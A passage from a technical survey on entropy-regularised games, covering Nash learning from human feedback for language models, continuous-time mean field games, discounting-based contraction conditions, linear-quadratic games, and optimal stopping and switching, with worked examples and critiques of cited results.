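Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.8 each. The Nash equilibrium gives each response equal probability. If the reference model chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the regularised equilibrium at temperature $\tau=1$ is 0.59, 0.18 and 0.23, and a model that always answers C would win 62 per cent of comparisons against it. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the ratio of two responses' probabilities at $\tau=1$ can differ from the reference model's ratio by at most a factor of $e$. At $\tau=0.1$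 the equilibrium is 0.40, 0.21 and 0.39, and always answering C wins 56 per cent.

Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, first takes a weighted geometric mean of the current policy and the reference policy. It then improves on this mixture, using the mixture as the opponent. With exact updates, the current policy converges to the regularised equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors. They also used an approximate version to train language models to summarise text.

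Later work improves the rate or removes the bias:

- Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, periodically update the reference policy in order to reach a Nash equilibrium of the original game.
- Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization*, use extragradient updates and prove geometric convergence in the regularised game.
- Tiapkin and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, prove that the relative entropy falls like $(1+2\tau)^{-N/2}$ after $N$ preference queries. By this rate, a thousandfold reduction takes about 76 queries at $\tau=0.1$ and 700 at $\tau=0.01$.

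The theorems fit this application better than they fit Stratego. If a policy is a table of probabilities for complete responses, each prompt defines a matrix game, so the results for magnetic mirror descent apply directly. The huge number of possible responses does not weaken the guarantee, because in equilibrium each response's probability is within a factor of $e^{1/\tau}$ of its probability under the reference model. The relative entropy of the equilibrium with respect to the reference model is therefore at most $1/\tau$.

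A real language model shares its parameters across prompts instead of using such a table, so improving one response changes many others. Training also estimates payoffs from a small sample of responses. The theorems do not cover these approximations. Even an exact solution would be an equilibrium for the preference model, which may differ from people's actual preferences.

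## Continuous-time mean field games with finitely many states

In the mean field games discussed so far, all agents move together at fixed time steps. But people can catch infections and customers can leave queues at any moment. In a continuous-time game with finitely many states, each agent can likewise jump between states at any moment, and its actions control how often it jumps and where it goes. Eich and colleagues extended entropy regularisation to these games in February 2026.

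### Jump rates and averaged actions

In continuous time, jump rates replace transition probabilities. If an agent in state $s$ uses action $a$ for a short time $h$, it jumps to another state $s'$ with probability about $h\,\lambda(s'\mid s,a,\mu)$. For convenience, we define $\lambda(s\mid s,a,\mu)$ as minus the sum of the rates to all other states, so that the rates from each state sum to zero. In the continuous version of the left–right game, an agent chooses between "stay" and "change". An agent that chooses "change" moves to the other side at a rate of 0.2, so a switch takes five time units on average.

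A policy $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ again gives the probability of each action. An agent cannot draw an independent action at every instant, because the resulting path of actions would be too irregular to define its rewards and jump rates. In the theory, the agent instead jumps at the average rate $\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\lambda(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t)$. An agent that chooses "change" half the time therefore switches sides at a rate of 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (Meng, Chen and Gao, 2026) implements such policies by drawing an action at each point of a time grid and holding it until the next.

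The forward equation for the mean field becomes a differential equation:

$$\frac{d\mu_t(s')}{dt}=\sum_s\sum_a\mu_t(s)\,\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\lambda(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t).$$

### From the soft recursion to a differential equation

The backward equation follows from the soft Bellman recursion if we let agents decide every $h$ time units and then shrink $h$. If $r$ is the reward per unit of time, one step earns $h\,r$. The value of an action is then

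$$Q_t(s,a)=V_{t+h}(s)+h\,q_t(s,a),\qquad q_t(s,a)=r(s,a,\mu_t)+\sum_{s'}\lambda(s'\mid s,a,\mu_t)\,V_{t+h}(s').$$

The first term is the same for every action, because an agent rarely jumps within a short step. Only the second term depends on the action, and it shrinks in proportion to $h$.

Let $\tau_h$ be the temperature at each decision. The common term cancels in the softmax, so the policy is proportional to $\exp(h\,q_t(s,a)/\tau_h)$. If $\tau_h$ stays fixed while $h$ goes to zero, the exponents go to zero and the policy becomes uniform. Suppose one of two actions is better by 1 per unit of time and $\tau_h=1$. The agent then chooses the better action with probability 0.731 at $h=1$, 0.525 at $h=0.1$ and 0.502 at $h=0.01$. This happens because the agent collects a full entropy bonus at each of its $T/h$ decisions while its total reward stays bounded, so only the bonus matters in the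 limit.

The bonus per decision must therefore shrink in proportion to $h$. With $\tau_h=h\tau$, the step length cancels and the policy is the softmax of $q_t(s,\cdot)/\tau$ for every $h$. If the bonus shrank faster than $h$, the limit would be the exact best response. The recursion for the values is now

$$V_t(s)=V_{t+h}(s)+h\,\tau\log\sum_a\exp\bigl(q_t(s,a)/\tau\bigr).$$

Subtracting $V_{t+h}(s)$, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ go to zero gives

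$$-\frac{dV_t(s)}{dt}=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\bigl(q_t(s,a)/\tau\bigr),$$

where $V_T$ is the final reward and $q_t$ now uses $V_t$. This is the entropy-regularised Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, or HJB equation. Eich and colleagues derive it from an objective that adds up $r+\tau H$ over time, where $H$ is the entropy of the agent's current choice. *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations for Maximum Entropy Optimal Control* (2020) had already derived equations of this kind for a single agent whose state moves deterministically.

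The temperature is now an amount of reward per unit of time, so its value depends on the unit chosen. A temperature of 60 per hour is the same as 1 per minute. The bias bound is still $\tau T\log|A|$, where $T$ is now a length of time, because there are $T/h$ decisions, each with a temperature of $h\tau$.

### Learning when the time step is short

The vanishing differences between actions also make learning from samples harder. With $h=0.01$, two actions whose values differ by 1 per unit of time have $Q$ values that differ by only 0.01, which a small estimation error can hide. Meng and colleagues therefore learn the rate $q_t$ and the value $V_t$ separately, for a single agent in a jump process with unknown jump rates. The rate they estimate equals the $q_t$ above up to a term that is the same for all actions, so its softmax gives the policy directly, and it does not depend on the time grid.

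They tested the method on the problem of an airline that sets prices continuously as seats sell. In a small network, the learned policy's revenue came within 2.39 per cent of a benchmark from dynamic programming with discretised time. In a network with about $5.9\times10^{13}$ states, where that benchmark is infeasible, the learned policy slightly outperformed two standard heuristics that are given the demand functions. The airline is the only agent in these tests. In a mean field game, the algorithm would also have to account for a population that changes with the policy.

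### How good an approximation small steps give

For a fixed mean field, the soft recursion with step $h$ is exactly Euler's method for the HJB equation. Euler's method follows the slope at the current point for one step, and its error shrinks in proportion to $h$. The mean field also changes with $h$, so bounding the error in the equilibrium takes a further argument. If the loop in continuous time is a contraction with factor $\kappa<1$, and discretisation changes the outcome of one round by at most $e$, then every equilibrium of the discretised game is within $e/(1-\kappa)$ of the continuous one. Above the contraction threshold, small steps therefore give equilibria close to the continuous one.

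Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025), in *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, prove related results without an entropy term. Their agents choose their transition probabilities and incur a strongly convex cost for moving fast, which makes the best response unique and gradual. With finitely many agents, a game in discrete time can have several symmetric equilibria in which each policy is optimal from every configuration of the agents. When the time step $h$ is small enough, there is only one, because an agent can hardly move within a step and the others' simultaneous choices matter little. This equilibrium converges to that of the continuous-time game as $h$ goes to zero. Making the cost of moving more convex has the same effect as shortening the step.

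The uniqueness proof for the mean field version requires both a short step and a short horizon. A mean field game with a long horizon can have several equilibria even in continuous time, unless it satisfies a condition such as monotonicity. These theorems don't cover the left–right game, because players can change sides without penalty.

### Existence at every temperature, convergence at high ones

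Eich and colleagues prove two theorems for games whose rates and rewards are Lipschitz continuous in the mean field. The first is that a regularised equilibrium exists for every $\tau>0$. Since the rates are bounded, mean fields and values change over time at a bounded speed. Because of the softmax, policies do too, with the same bound for every policy that the loop can produce. The policies that satisfy this bound form a compact convex set, and by Schauder's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from such a set to itself has a fixed point. The argument fails at $\tau=0$ because an exact best response can switch abruptly from one action to another.

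The second theorem extends the contraction result of Cui and Koeppl. Each round of the loop solves the forward equation for the current policy, then solves the HJB equation and takes the softmax. Eich and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of this map goes to zero as $\tau$ grows, so the loop converges to a unique equilibrium at high enough temperatures. When the rates depend on the population, their printed estimate omits a factor for how much the values differ between states. The theorem still holds because these differences stay bounded at all temperatures.

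### What the theorem guarantees in the left–right game

In the left–right game of Eich and colleagues, agents on the left lose twice the share of agents there, and agents on the right lose the share on the right. The game lasts 50 time units and starts with 40 per cent on the left. The proof gives an explicit bound on the Lipschitz constant, with two large factors:

- A change in the policy can change the mean field by up to $1.7\times10^{17}$ times as much, because the bound contains $\exp(2\times2\times0.2\times50)=\exp(40)$.
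- A change in the mean field can change the next policy by up to about $5\times10^8/\tau$ times as much, because the bound on the values contains $\exp(20)$.

The temperature threshold for the guarantee is therefore about $10^{26}$. At that temperature, agents choose "stay" and "change" with almost equal probability. Each extra time unit in the horizon multiplies the threshold by $e^{1.2}\approx3.3$.

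This growth comes from the proof, which lets every error grow exponentially at the maximum rate. But two populations that follow the same jump rates cannot move apart in $\ell_1$ distance, and averaging over an agent's next state cannot enlarge an error in the values. Suppose the rates do not depend on the population. Let $L$ be the most that a reward can change per unit of change in the mean field, and let $B$ be the largest sum of the absolute rates for any state and action, which is twice the fastest total jump rate. A policy change of size $x$ then shifts the mean field by at most $BTx$ and the values by at most $LBT^2x/2$. The loop is a contraction if

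$$\tau>LBT\Bigl(1+\frac{BT}{2}\Bigr).$$

With $L=1$, $B=0.4$ and $T=50$, the threshold is 220. It grows with the square of the horizon, as in discrete time.

The game's own equations give the exact picture. Let $m_t$ be the share of agents on the left and $D_t$ the value of being on the right minus the value of being on the left. On the left, "change" is better than "stay" by $0.2D_t$, and on the right it is worse by the same amount. If $c_t$ is the probability of "change" on the left, then it is $1-c_t$ on the right, and

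$$\frac{dm_t}{dt}=0.2\,(1-c_t-m_t),\qquad -\frac{dD_t}{dt}=3m_t-1-0.2D_t,\qquad c_t=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-0.2D_t/\tau)}.$$

The temperature appears only in the last equation. If $c$ changes by at most $x$, then $m$ changes by at most $x$, $D$ by at most $3x/0.2=15x$, and the new $c$ by at most $0.75x/\tau$. The loop is therefore a contraction for every horizon when $\tau>0.75$.

| Calculation for the left–right game, $T=50$ | Loop converges above |
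|---|---|
| Constants in the proof of Eich and colleagues | about $10^{26}$ |
| Errors in populations and values do not grow by themselves | 220 |
| Exact equations of the game | 0.75 |

The last threshold is the same as in the one-move game with unequal penalties. In the middle of a long game, $m$ and $D$ are nearly constant, and setting their derivatives to zero gives

$$m=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl((3m-1)/\tau\bigr)},$$

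which is the equation for the one-move equilibrium with the two sides exchanged. An agent that deviates therefore gains the same amount per unit of time as in a single play of the one-move game.

### Experiments on three games

Eich and colleagues compare the loop with a version that averages mean fields, which they call fictitious play. In each round, the new mean field gets a constant weight $w$ and the old average gets $1-w$. They leave a convergence proof for this version to future work, whereas Xie and colleagues proved convergence for an entropy-regularised form of fictitious play in discrete time.

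In the left–right game, both methods converged at $\tau=1$. At $\tau=0.1$ the plain loop oscillated, while averaging still converged and reached a lower exploitability. By the equations above, the plain loop oscillates because each round near the equilibrium reverses a small error and multiplies it by about 6.3. With averaging, the factor becomes $1-w-6.3w$. The error shrinks if the size of this factor is below 1, which requires $w$ to be less than about 0.27, so the average must keep more than about 73 per cent of its old value.

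The second game has ten states, two actions and a horizon of 10. Eich and colleagues drew the jump rates and part of the rewards at random, and added a reward of $-\log\mu_t(s)$ that keeps agents away from crowded states. Averaging converged at temperatures of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.002, and exploitability fell with the temperature. The bias bound guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.69 at $\tau=0.1$ and at most 0.014 at $\tau=0.002$. The logarithm puts this game outside the theorems, as it does the bar game that Isobe and colleagues tested.

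Averaging failed at $\tau=0.001$, probably also because the weight was constant. The reaction of a softmax policy grows like $1/\tau$, so halving a low temperature roughly halves the largest weight that works. In the left–right game, this limit is about 0.006 at $\tau=0.002$ and 0.003 at $\tau=0.001$. A smaller weight might have restored convergence in the random game, though it would have needed more rounds. A weight that shrinks over time would eventually fall below any such limit.

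The third game is an epidemic over 10 time units that starts with 1 per cent of agents infected. A susceptible agent who is not in quarantine becomes infected at a rate of 5 times the infected share, and infected agents recover at a rate of 0.2. An agent loses 10 per unit of time while infected, 2 per unit of time while in quarantine, and a further 35 if infected at the end. The printed reward formula also applies the infection penalty to susceptible agents in quarantine, which looks like a misprint.

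Eich and colleagues computed regularised equilibria at temperatures between 0.1 and 10. Infections stayed low at low temperatures and rose with the temperature. When almost everyone is susceptible, the epidemic stops growing only if agents go out less than 4 per cent of the time, since $5\times0.04=0.2$. Under a softmax policy, agents go out this rarely only if quarantine is better by about $3.2\tau$ per unit of time. If agents chose at random, they would be in quarantine half the time, and the infected share would approach 92 per cent within a few time units. A small change in individual behaviour can have a large effect on the population, so the temperature affects the model's predictions as well as the algorithm.

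None of these experiments includes a time-discretised baseline. Eich and colleagues argue that discretising time can make results inaccurate and sensitive to the step size, and that solvers for differential equations can adapt their steps. But they solve all equations with a fixed step of 0.01. They use a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which combines four slopes per step and is usually far more accurate than Euler's method. The experiments show that the method of Eich and colleagues works on small games, but not that it works better than solving a discretised game with the same amount of computation.

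### A condition that does not depend on the horizon

Six months later, *Horizon-Independent Contraction for Continuous-Time Discounted Regularized Mean-Field Games* (Yan, Aydın and Başar, 2026) removed the horizon from the contraction condition for agents who discount the future. These agents give a reward that arrives after a delay of $t$ the weight $e^{-\delta t}$, where $\delta$ is the discount rate. Discounting adds the term $-\delta V_t(s)$ to the right side of the HJB equation.

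Their condition uses these constants:

- $B$ is again the largest sum of the absolute jump rates for any state and action.
- $L_c$ and $L_\Lambda$ limit how much the running cost and the jump rates change with the mean field. For $L_\Lambda$, the change in the rates is half the sum of their absolute changes.
- $M_c$ is the largest absolute running cost, and $\mathrm{sp}(g)$ is the largest final cost minus the smallest.
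- $\eta$ is a number between $B+2L_\Lambda$ and $\delta-B$ that the user may choose freely.

For every finite horizon, the loop converges to a unique regularised equilibrium if

$$\kappa=\frac{B}{\eta-B-2L_\Lambda}\cdot\frac1\tau\cdot\Bigl(L_c+L_\Lambda\Bigl(\mathrm{sp}(g)+\frac{2M_c}{\delta-B}\Bigr)\Bigr)\Bigl(1+\frac{B}{\delta-B-\eta}\Bigr)<1.$$

The number $\eta$ defines how the proof measures distance. It multiplies a difference between two policies at time $t$ by $e^{-\eta t}$, so later differences count less. The forward equation carries errors to later times, and the proof lets them grow at a rate of up to $B+2L_\Lambda$. A larger $\eta$ outweighs this growth. The HJB equation carries errors back to earlier times, where they count more, so the discount rate must outweigh both $\eta$ and a growth rate of $B$. A suitable $\eta$ exists only if

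$$\delta>2B+2L_\Lambda.$$

The best choice of $\eta$ turns the condition into

$$\tau>\frac{B\,C}{\bigl(\sqrt{\delta-B-2L_\Lambda}-\sqrt B\bigr)^2},\qquad C=L_c+L_\Lambda\Bigl(\mathrm{sp}(g)+\frac{2M_c}{\delta-B}\Bigr).$$

Yan and colleagues also give a smaller factor for short horizons, which they find by solving one equation numerically. It rises to the horizon-independent factor as $T$ grows. In their example, the factor is 0.391 at $T=5$ and 0.709 at $T=100$, with a limit of 0.712. The example only checks the formula, because no game can have both $B+2L_\Lambda=0.2$ and $B=0.3$.

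Although $\kappa$ does not depend on the horizon $T$, the number of rounds sufficient to guarantee a given accuracy can. With $\eta=1.2$ and $T=50$, differences at the end of the game are weighted $e^{60}$ times less than differences at the start. If $\kappa=1/2$, this weighting adds about 87 rounds to the theorem's bound, and the number of added rounds grows in proportion to $T$.

### How much discounting the condition needs

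In the left–right game $B=0.4$, $L_\Lambda=0$, $L_c=1$ and there is no final cost, so the discount rate must exceed 0.8. At $\delta=2$ the best choice is $\eta=1.2$, which gives

$$\kappa=\frac{0.4}{0.8}\cdot\frac1\tau\cdot\Bigl(1+\frac{0.4}{0.4}\Bigr)=\frac1\tau.$$

The loop therefore converges for every $\tau$ above 1, whereas the earlier proof guaranteed convergence only for $\tau$ above about $10^{26}$. But agents with $\delta=2$ look only about $1/\delta=0.5$ time units ahead, while a switch takes five time units on average. They weight a reward five time units away by $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005.

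The same limitation applies to every game. Since $B$ is twice the fastest total jump rate, $\delta>2B$ means that agents look ahead less than a quarter of the average time between jumps at that rate. In the epidemic game, $B=10$ and $L_\Lambda=2.5$, so $\delta$ must exceed 25. Agents would then look less than 0.04 time units ahead, while an infection lasts five time units on average.

Discounting also changes the solution. In the left–right game, the equation for $D$ becomes $-dD_t/dt=3m_t-1-(0.2+\delta)D_t$. In the middle of a long game, this makes $D$ smaller by a factor of $(0.2+\delta)/0.2$ for a given $m_t$. At $\delta=2$ the factor is 11, so the agents behave like undiscounted agents at a temperature eleven times as high. At $\tau=1$, 48.9 per cent of them are on the left, compared with 42.9 per cent without discounting and 33.3 per cent in the Nash equilibrium.

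| Discount rate $\delta$ | Look-ahead $1/\delta$ | Theorem guarantees convergence above | Loop is a contraction above | Undiscounted temperature with the same long-run behaviour as the guaranteed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19.8 | 0.125 | 119 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.068 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.036 | 5.3 |

The fourth column is $0.15/(0.2+\delta)$, calculated as for the undiscounted game. At these temperatures, long-run behaviour is always the same as in the undiscounted game at $\tau=0.75$. Discounting lets the loop converge at a lower temperature, but in this game it doesn't bring the long-run equilibrium closer to Nash.

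Yan and colleagues attribute the minimum discount rate to continuous time, since the corresponding results in discrete time do not need it. Much of it seems to come from the way the proof bounds errors. If we again use the fact that errors in populations and values do not grow by themselves, $\eta$ only has to lie between $2L_\Lambda$ and $\delta$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{B}{\eta-2L_\Lambda}\cdot\frac1\tau\cdot\Bigl(L_c+L_\Lambda\Bigl(\mathrm{sp}(g)+\frac{2M_c}{\delta}\Bigr)\Bigr)\Bigl(1+\frac{B}{\delta-\eta}\Bigr)<1.$$

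When rates do not depend on the population, any positive discount rate then gives a threshold that is the same for all horizons. In the left–right game this threshold is 0.48 at $\delta=2$ and 19.8 at $\delta=0.2$, where agents look ahead five time units. In the epidemic game, the minimum discount rate falls from 25 to 5, at which agents still look ahead only 0.2 time units.

### Infinite horizons and undiscounted games

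The condition of Yan and colleagues also covers infinite-horizon games, in which policies and the mean field may keep changing over time. If $\kappa<1$, such a game has a unique regularised equilibrium. At time $t$, the finite-horizon equilibrium differs from it by at most a constant times $e^{-\eta(T-t)}$, so the finite horizon matters only near the end. In the left–right game with $\delta=2$ and $\tau=2$, the two policies differ by at most 0.002 in $\ell_1$ distance five time units before the end. Earlier proofs in discrete time needed a stronger condition to obtain an exponential rate.

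A further bound compares the discounted equilibrium $\pi^\delta$ with any undiscounted equilibrium $\pi^0$ at the same temperature. With $M_g$ the largest absolute final cost, it is

$$\max_t\,e^{-\eta t}\,\|\pi^\delta_t-\pi^0_t\|\;\le\;\frac{B\,\delta}{\tau(1-\kappa)}\Bigl(\frac{M_c+\tau\log|A|}{2}\,T^2+M_g\,T\Bigr),$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest $\ell_1$ distance over all states. The argument needs a contraction only in the discounted game. Yan and colleagues assume that an undiscounted equilibrium exists, and the existence theorem of Eich and colleagues guarantees this. The bound follows from comparing the two objectives. Discounting changes the weight of a cost after a delay of $t$ by at most $\delta t$, and adding up these changes over the horizon gives the factor $\delta T^2/2$.

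The bound would be useful for small $\delta$, but the contraction condition requires a large $\delta$. In the left–right game with $T=50$, $\delta=2$ and $\tau=2$, the bound is about 3,400, although two policies can never differ by more than 2. With these values of $\delta$ and $\tau$, it is informative only for horizons shorter than about 1.2 time units. In the middle of the long game, the two policies differ by about 0.08, because both are close to uniform at $\tau=2$. The bound therefore does not justify solving a strongly discounted game in place of a long undiscounted one.

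### Which discrete-time results carry over

| Result in discrete game time | Continuous game time, finitely many states |
|---|---|
| Softmax policy and soft recursion | Carry over, with $\tau$ as a reward per unit of time |
| Existence of a regularised equilibrium at every $\tau>0$ | Eich and colleagues prove it |
| Contraction of the loop at high temperatures | Eich and colleagues prove it for finite horizons |
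| Contraction for all horizons at once under discounting | Yan and colleagues prove it for large enough discount rates |
| Exploitability of at most $\tau T\log\lvert A\rvert$ | The same argument works |
| Convergence of finite-horizon to infinite-horizon equilibria | Yan and colleagues prove it, with a rate |
| Entropy-regularised fictitious play | Experiments only, with a constant weight |
| Contraction for stationary equilibria | Yan and colleagues leave it open |
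| Mirror descent at any temperature in monotone games | Neither 2026 paper covers it |
| Moving reference policies | Neither 2026 paper covers them |
| Learning from samples | Meng and colleagues cover a single agent, but not a game |

Stationary equilibria are harder in continuous time because each round requires finding a distribution that the jump rates leave unchanged, and a proof requires bounding how much this distribution changes with the policy. In discrete time, *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* avoids this by advancing the population by only one time step per round. But the probability in its minorization condition tends to zero as the time step shrinks, so the paper's constants do not carry over directly to continuous time.

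Monotone games look more promising. When the rates do not depend on the population, the calculation behind $dD/dt\le-\tau D$, where $D$ is the relative entropy to the regularised equilibrium, has the same form, with integrals over game time replacing sums over steps. A full proof would also need to show that the differential equation for the policies has a solution and that small learning steps follow it. Such a proof would matter in practice because the random game and the left–right game are both monotone, and the contraction theorems do not cover the low temperatures at which averaging worked in the experiments.

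## Continuous-time games with continuous states, stopping and switching

Prices, inventories and positions change continuously and can take any value, so a jump process on finitely many states does not describe them well. Models of such games usually let an agent's state $X_t$ follow a stochastic differential equation,

$$dX_t=b(X_t,m_t,a_t)\,dt+s(X_t,m_t,a_t)\,dW_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action and $m_t$ describes the population. The drift $b$ is the average speed of the state, and the volatility $s$ scales its random movement. $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time $h$ has mean zero and variance $h$.

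### Relaxed controls and sampled actions

A relaxed control gives a distribution $\pi_t$ over actions at each instant. As with jump rates, the theory averages over $\pi_t$, here the drift and the squared volatility:

$$dX_t=\Bigl(\int b\,\pi_t(a)\,da\Bigr)dt+\sqrt{\int s^2\,\pi_t(a)\,da}\;dW_t.$$

It averages $s^2$ rather than $s$ because the variances of successive small movements add up. Suppose the volatility is $s_0+Da$ and the action $a$ has mean $u$ and variance $v$. The average of $s^2$ is then $(s_0+Du)^2+D^2v$, so random actions make the state noisier only if actions affect volatility ($D\neq0$).

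*Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares this averaged process with the process produced when an agent draws its actions on a time grid, as the longest gap in the grid shrinks. It distinguishes the pathwise error, the difference between the two paths, from the weak error, the difference between expected values.

For example, if the action is the drift itself and an agent draws a new action with variance $v$ every $h$ time units, its position at time $T$ differs from the averaged position by a random amount with mean zero and variance $vhT$. With $v=T=1$ and $h=0.01$, the typical pathwise error is 0.1, but the expected position is exact and the expected squared position is off by only 0.01.

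If actions affect volatility, the pathwise error may not shrink as the grid is refined. Let $dX_t=a_t\,dW_t$, where the agent draws $a_t=1$ or $a_t=-1$ with equal probability. The averaged equation is $dX_t=dW_t$. On every grid, the sampled process has the same distribution as the averaged one, but the mean squared difference between them at time $T$ is $2T$. A mean field game depends on the population's distribution, so the weak error matters more here.

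### Linear-quadratic games

In a linear-quadratic game, the state and action enter the equation of motion linearly and the costs quadratically. Liu (2026) studies a general version in *Nash Bounds for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Games with Continuous Types*. A simpler case has drift $AX+\bar Am+Ba$, volatility $s_0+Da$ and running cost $\tfrac12QX^2+\tfrac12Ra^2$, where $m$ is now the population's mean state.

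The least expected cost from state $x$ has the form $V(t,x)=\tfrac12P_tx^2+g_tx+c_t$. The terms of the HJB equation that depend on the action are

$$\tfrac12Ra^2+B(P_tx+g_t)\,a+\tfrac12P_t(s_0+Da)^2.$$

With an entropy term, the agent's density is proportional to the exponential of minus this expression divided by $\tau$. The expression is quadratic in $a$, so the policy is Gaussian. Its mean is the action that minimises the expression, and its variance is

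$$\frac{\tau}{R+D^2P_t}.$$

An agent therefore randomises less if its actions are heavily penalised (large $R$) or if the noise they add to the state is heavily penalised (large $D^2P_t$).

The temperature $\tau$ does not affect the mean of the policy. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, which here is the same in every state, so the temperature changes only the constant $c_t$. The equations for $P_t$ and $g_t$, which determine the mean action, do not contain $\tau$.

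Two papers cover special cases. *Exploratory LQG Mean Field Games with Entropy Regularization* (Firoozi and Jaimungal, 2020) takes $D=0$ and allows several groups of agents and several action dimensions. The covariance of the policy is then $\tau R^{-1}$. The paper proves that the regularised game has a solution exactly when the original one does, and that both have the same mean field. *Entropy Regularization for Mean Field Games with Learning* (Guo, Xu and Zariphopoulou, 2020) takes $R=0$, so agents avoid large actions only because these add noise. In this game, higher temperatures spread the population out but leave its mean unchanged.

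In all these games, randomising worsens an agent's objective by $\tau/2$ per unit of time for each action dimension, because half the curvature $R+D^2P_t$ times the variance is always $\tau/2$. With $d$ dimensions and a discount rate $\delta$, the total loss is $d\tau/(2\delta)$. Firoozi and Jaimungal give $\tau/(2\delta)$, which is correct for one dimension. Since the mean path is the same as without entropy, this loss is also the exploitability of the policy in the original game. An agent can remove it by always playing the mean action.

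### Does entropy speed up convergence?

The mean action does not depend on $\tau$, so alternately computing the best response to a mean path and the mean path that results gives the same sequence of mean paths at every temperature. Adding entropy therefore cannot make a divergent iteration converge.

A game with one decision illustrates this. Each agent chooses a number $a$ and pays $\tfrac12a^2+2am$, where $m$ is the population's average choice. The best response is $-2m$, and the regularised response is a Gaussian with mean $-2m$ and variance $\tau$. The only equilibrium average is zero, but the average doubles in size every round. The result is different if actions must lie between $-1$ and 1:

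| Average choice | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number allowed, every $\tau$ | 0.40 | −0.80 | 1.60 | −3.20 | 6.40 |
| Between −1 and 1, no entropy | 0.40 | −0.80 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Between −1 and 1, $\tau=1$ | 0.40 | −0.23 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.04 |

The softmax bound from earlier sections makes the response steadier on a bounded interval, but it does not help on the whole line, because the change in the cost $2am$ is unbounded there.

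Guo and colleagues state that entropy helps stabilise and accelerate convergence. Their theorems give explicit equilibria but do not compare the convergence of any algorithm with and without entropy. Their evidence for the claim is one experiment with a horizon of 0.1, divided into five steps. The algorithm estimates gradients from simulated play, without access to the game's parameters. It converged in five rounds at $\tau=1$ and in three at $\tau=3$, but did not converge without entropy.

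This probably reflects the search for a policy, not the interaction between agents. The algorithm also has to learn the policy's variance. Without entropy, the best variance is zero, which is at the edge of the allowed range, so a noisy gradient step can easily overshoot it. A positive temperature moves the best variance away from the edge. The faster run also had a more biased target. By the formula above, that target's exploitability is 0.15, compared with an agent's expected loss of about 0.64 at the Nash equilibrium.

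Guo and colleagues also conclude that agents should explore less towards the end. By their formula, this holds only if the final penalty for being away from the average is large enough. In the experiment, the penalty weight was 2, above the threshold of 0.48, so the best variance at $\tau=1$ fell from 0.19 to 0.125. With a final weight below 0.48, it would rise.

Guo and colleagues also study a regulariser that biases the mean action. It adds a bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for actions that the rest of the population rarely takes, which multiplies the mean action by $1+\lambda/\tau$. If $\lambda$ and $\tau$ go to zero at a fixed ratio, the policy approaches a deterministic one that is not an equilibrium of the original game.

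Random actions do help when the parameters are unknown. An agent that always plays $a=-Kx$ can observe only the combined effect $A-BK$ of its state and action on the drift. Varying the action independently of the state lets it estimate $A$ and $B$ separately. Firoozi and Jaimungal propose a learning algorithm for traders that uses Gaussian policies in this way, but they do not prove that it converges.

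These mean field policies are also approximate equilibria with $N$ agents. Firoozi and Jaimungal's proof gives an error of order $1/\sqrt N$, plus a term for differences between the groups' actual and assumed sizes. Liu proves an error of order $1/N$ for agents whose parameters vary continuously, even if a deviating agent can observe everyone's state and parameters. The improvement is plausible because a policy optimal for the predicted mean loses only in proportion to the square of the prediction error, and random errors in the mean are of order $1/\sqrt N$. Liu measures the gain from deviating in the regularised game. For fixed parameters and a fixed predicted mean, exploration adds a term proportional to $\tau$ to this gain.

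### Entropy as a proof device

Entropy can also help to prove that a game without an entropy term has an equilibrium. The usual argument has three steps:

1. For each $\tau>0$ the best response is unique and changes continuously with the population, so a fixed-point theorem gives a regularised equilibrium.
2. Bounds that hold for all small $\tau$ place these equilibria in a compact set. Some sequence of temperatures going to zero therefore has equilibria that converge.
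3. A separate argument shows that the limit is an equilibrium of the original game.

The limit may still be randomised, in which case it is called a relaxed equilibrium. Randomisation is unavoidable in the left–right game, whose only equilibrium is to choose left or right with equal probability.

Compactness alone gives no method for computing the regularised equilibria and does not determine how low the temperature must be for a given accuracy. An algorithm needs its own convergence proof, usually under stronger assumptions.

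### Optimal stopping

In a stopping game, each agent decides when to make one irreversible move, such as selling an asset or leaving a market. An agent's reward depends on which agents are still active and on when and in what state the others stopped. A small change in the population can shift the best stopping time for many agents at once, so best responses are hard to control.

Dianetti, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping*, let an agent choose the probability $\xi_t$ of having stopped by time $t$. This probability can only rise, gradually or in jumps, and an ordinary stopping time is the special case in which it jumps from 0 to 1. An entropy term makes the objective strictly concave in $\xi$, so the agent can do better by raising the probability gradually than by raising it from 0 to 1 all at once.

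Dianetti and colleagues prove that a regularised equilibrium exists and that a subsequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original game as $\tau$ goes to zero. Under the Lasry–Lions condition, the whole family converges, so the limit does not depend on the sequence of temperatures.

They also give two fictitious-play algorithms for the regularised game and prove that both converge. One requires the Lasry–Lions condition, and the other requires supermodular rewards, which make agents want to move in the same direction as the others, as in a bank run. Supermodular games can have several equilibria, so the second proof covers games in which the usual uniqueness argument fails.

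### Optimal switching

In *Mean Field Competition of Optimal Switching*, Liang, Wang and Yu (2026) study a race to finish a project. Agents choose among finitely many positive effort levels. Higher effort makes an agent finish sooner on average, but effort and each change of level reduce its payoff. An agent that finishes after a share $F$ of the others have finished wins a prize $w(F)$, which falls as $F$ rises.

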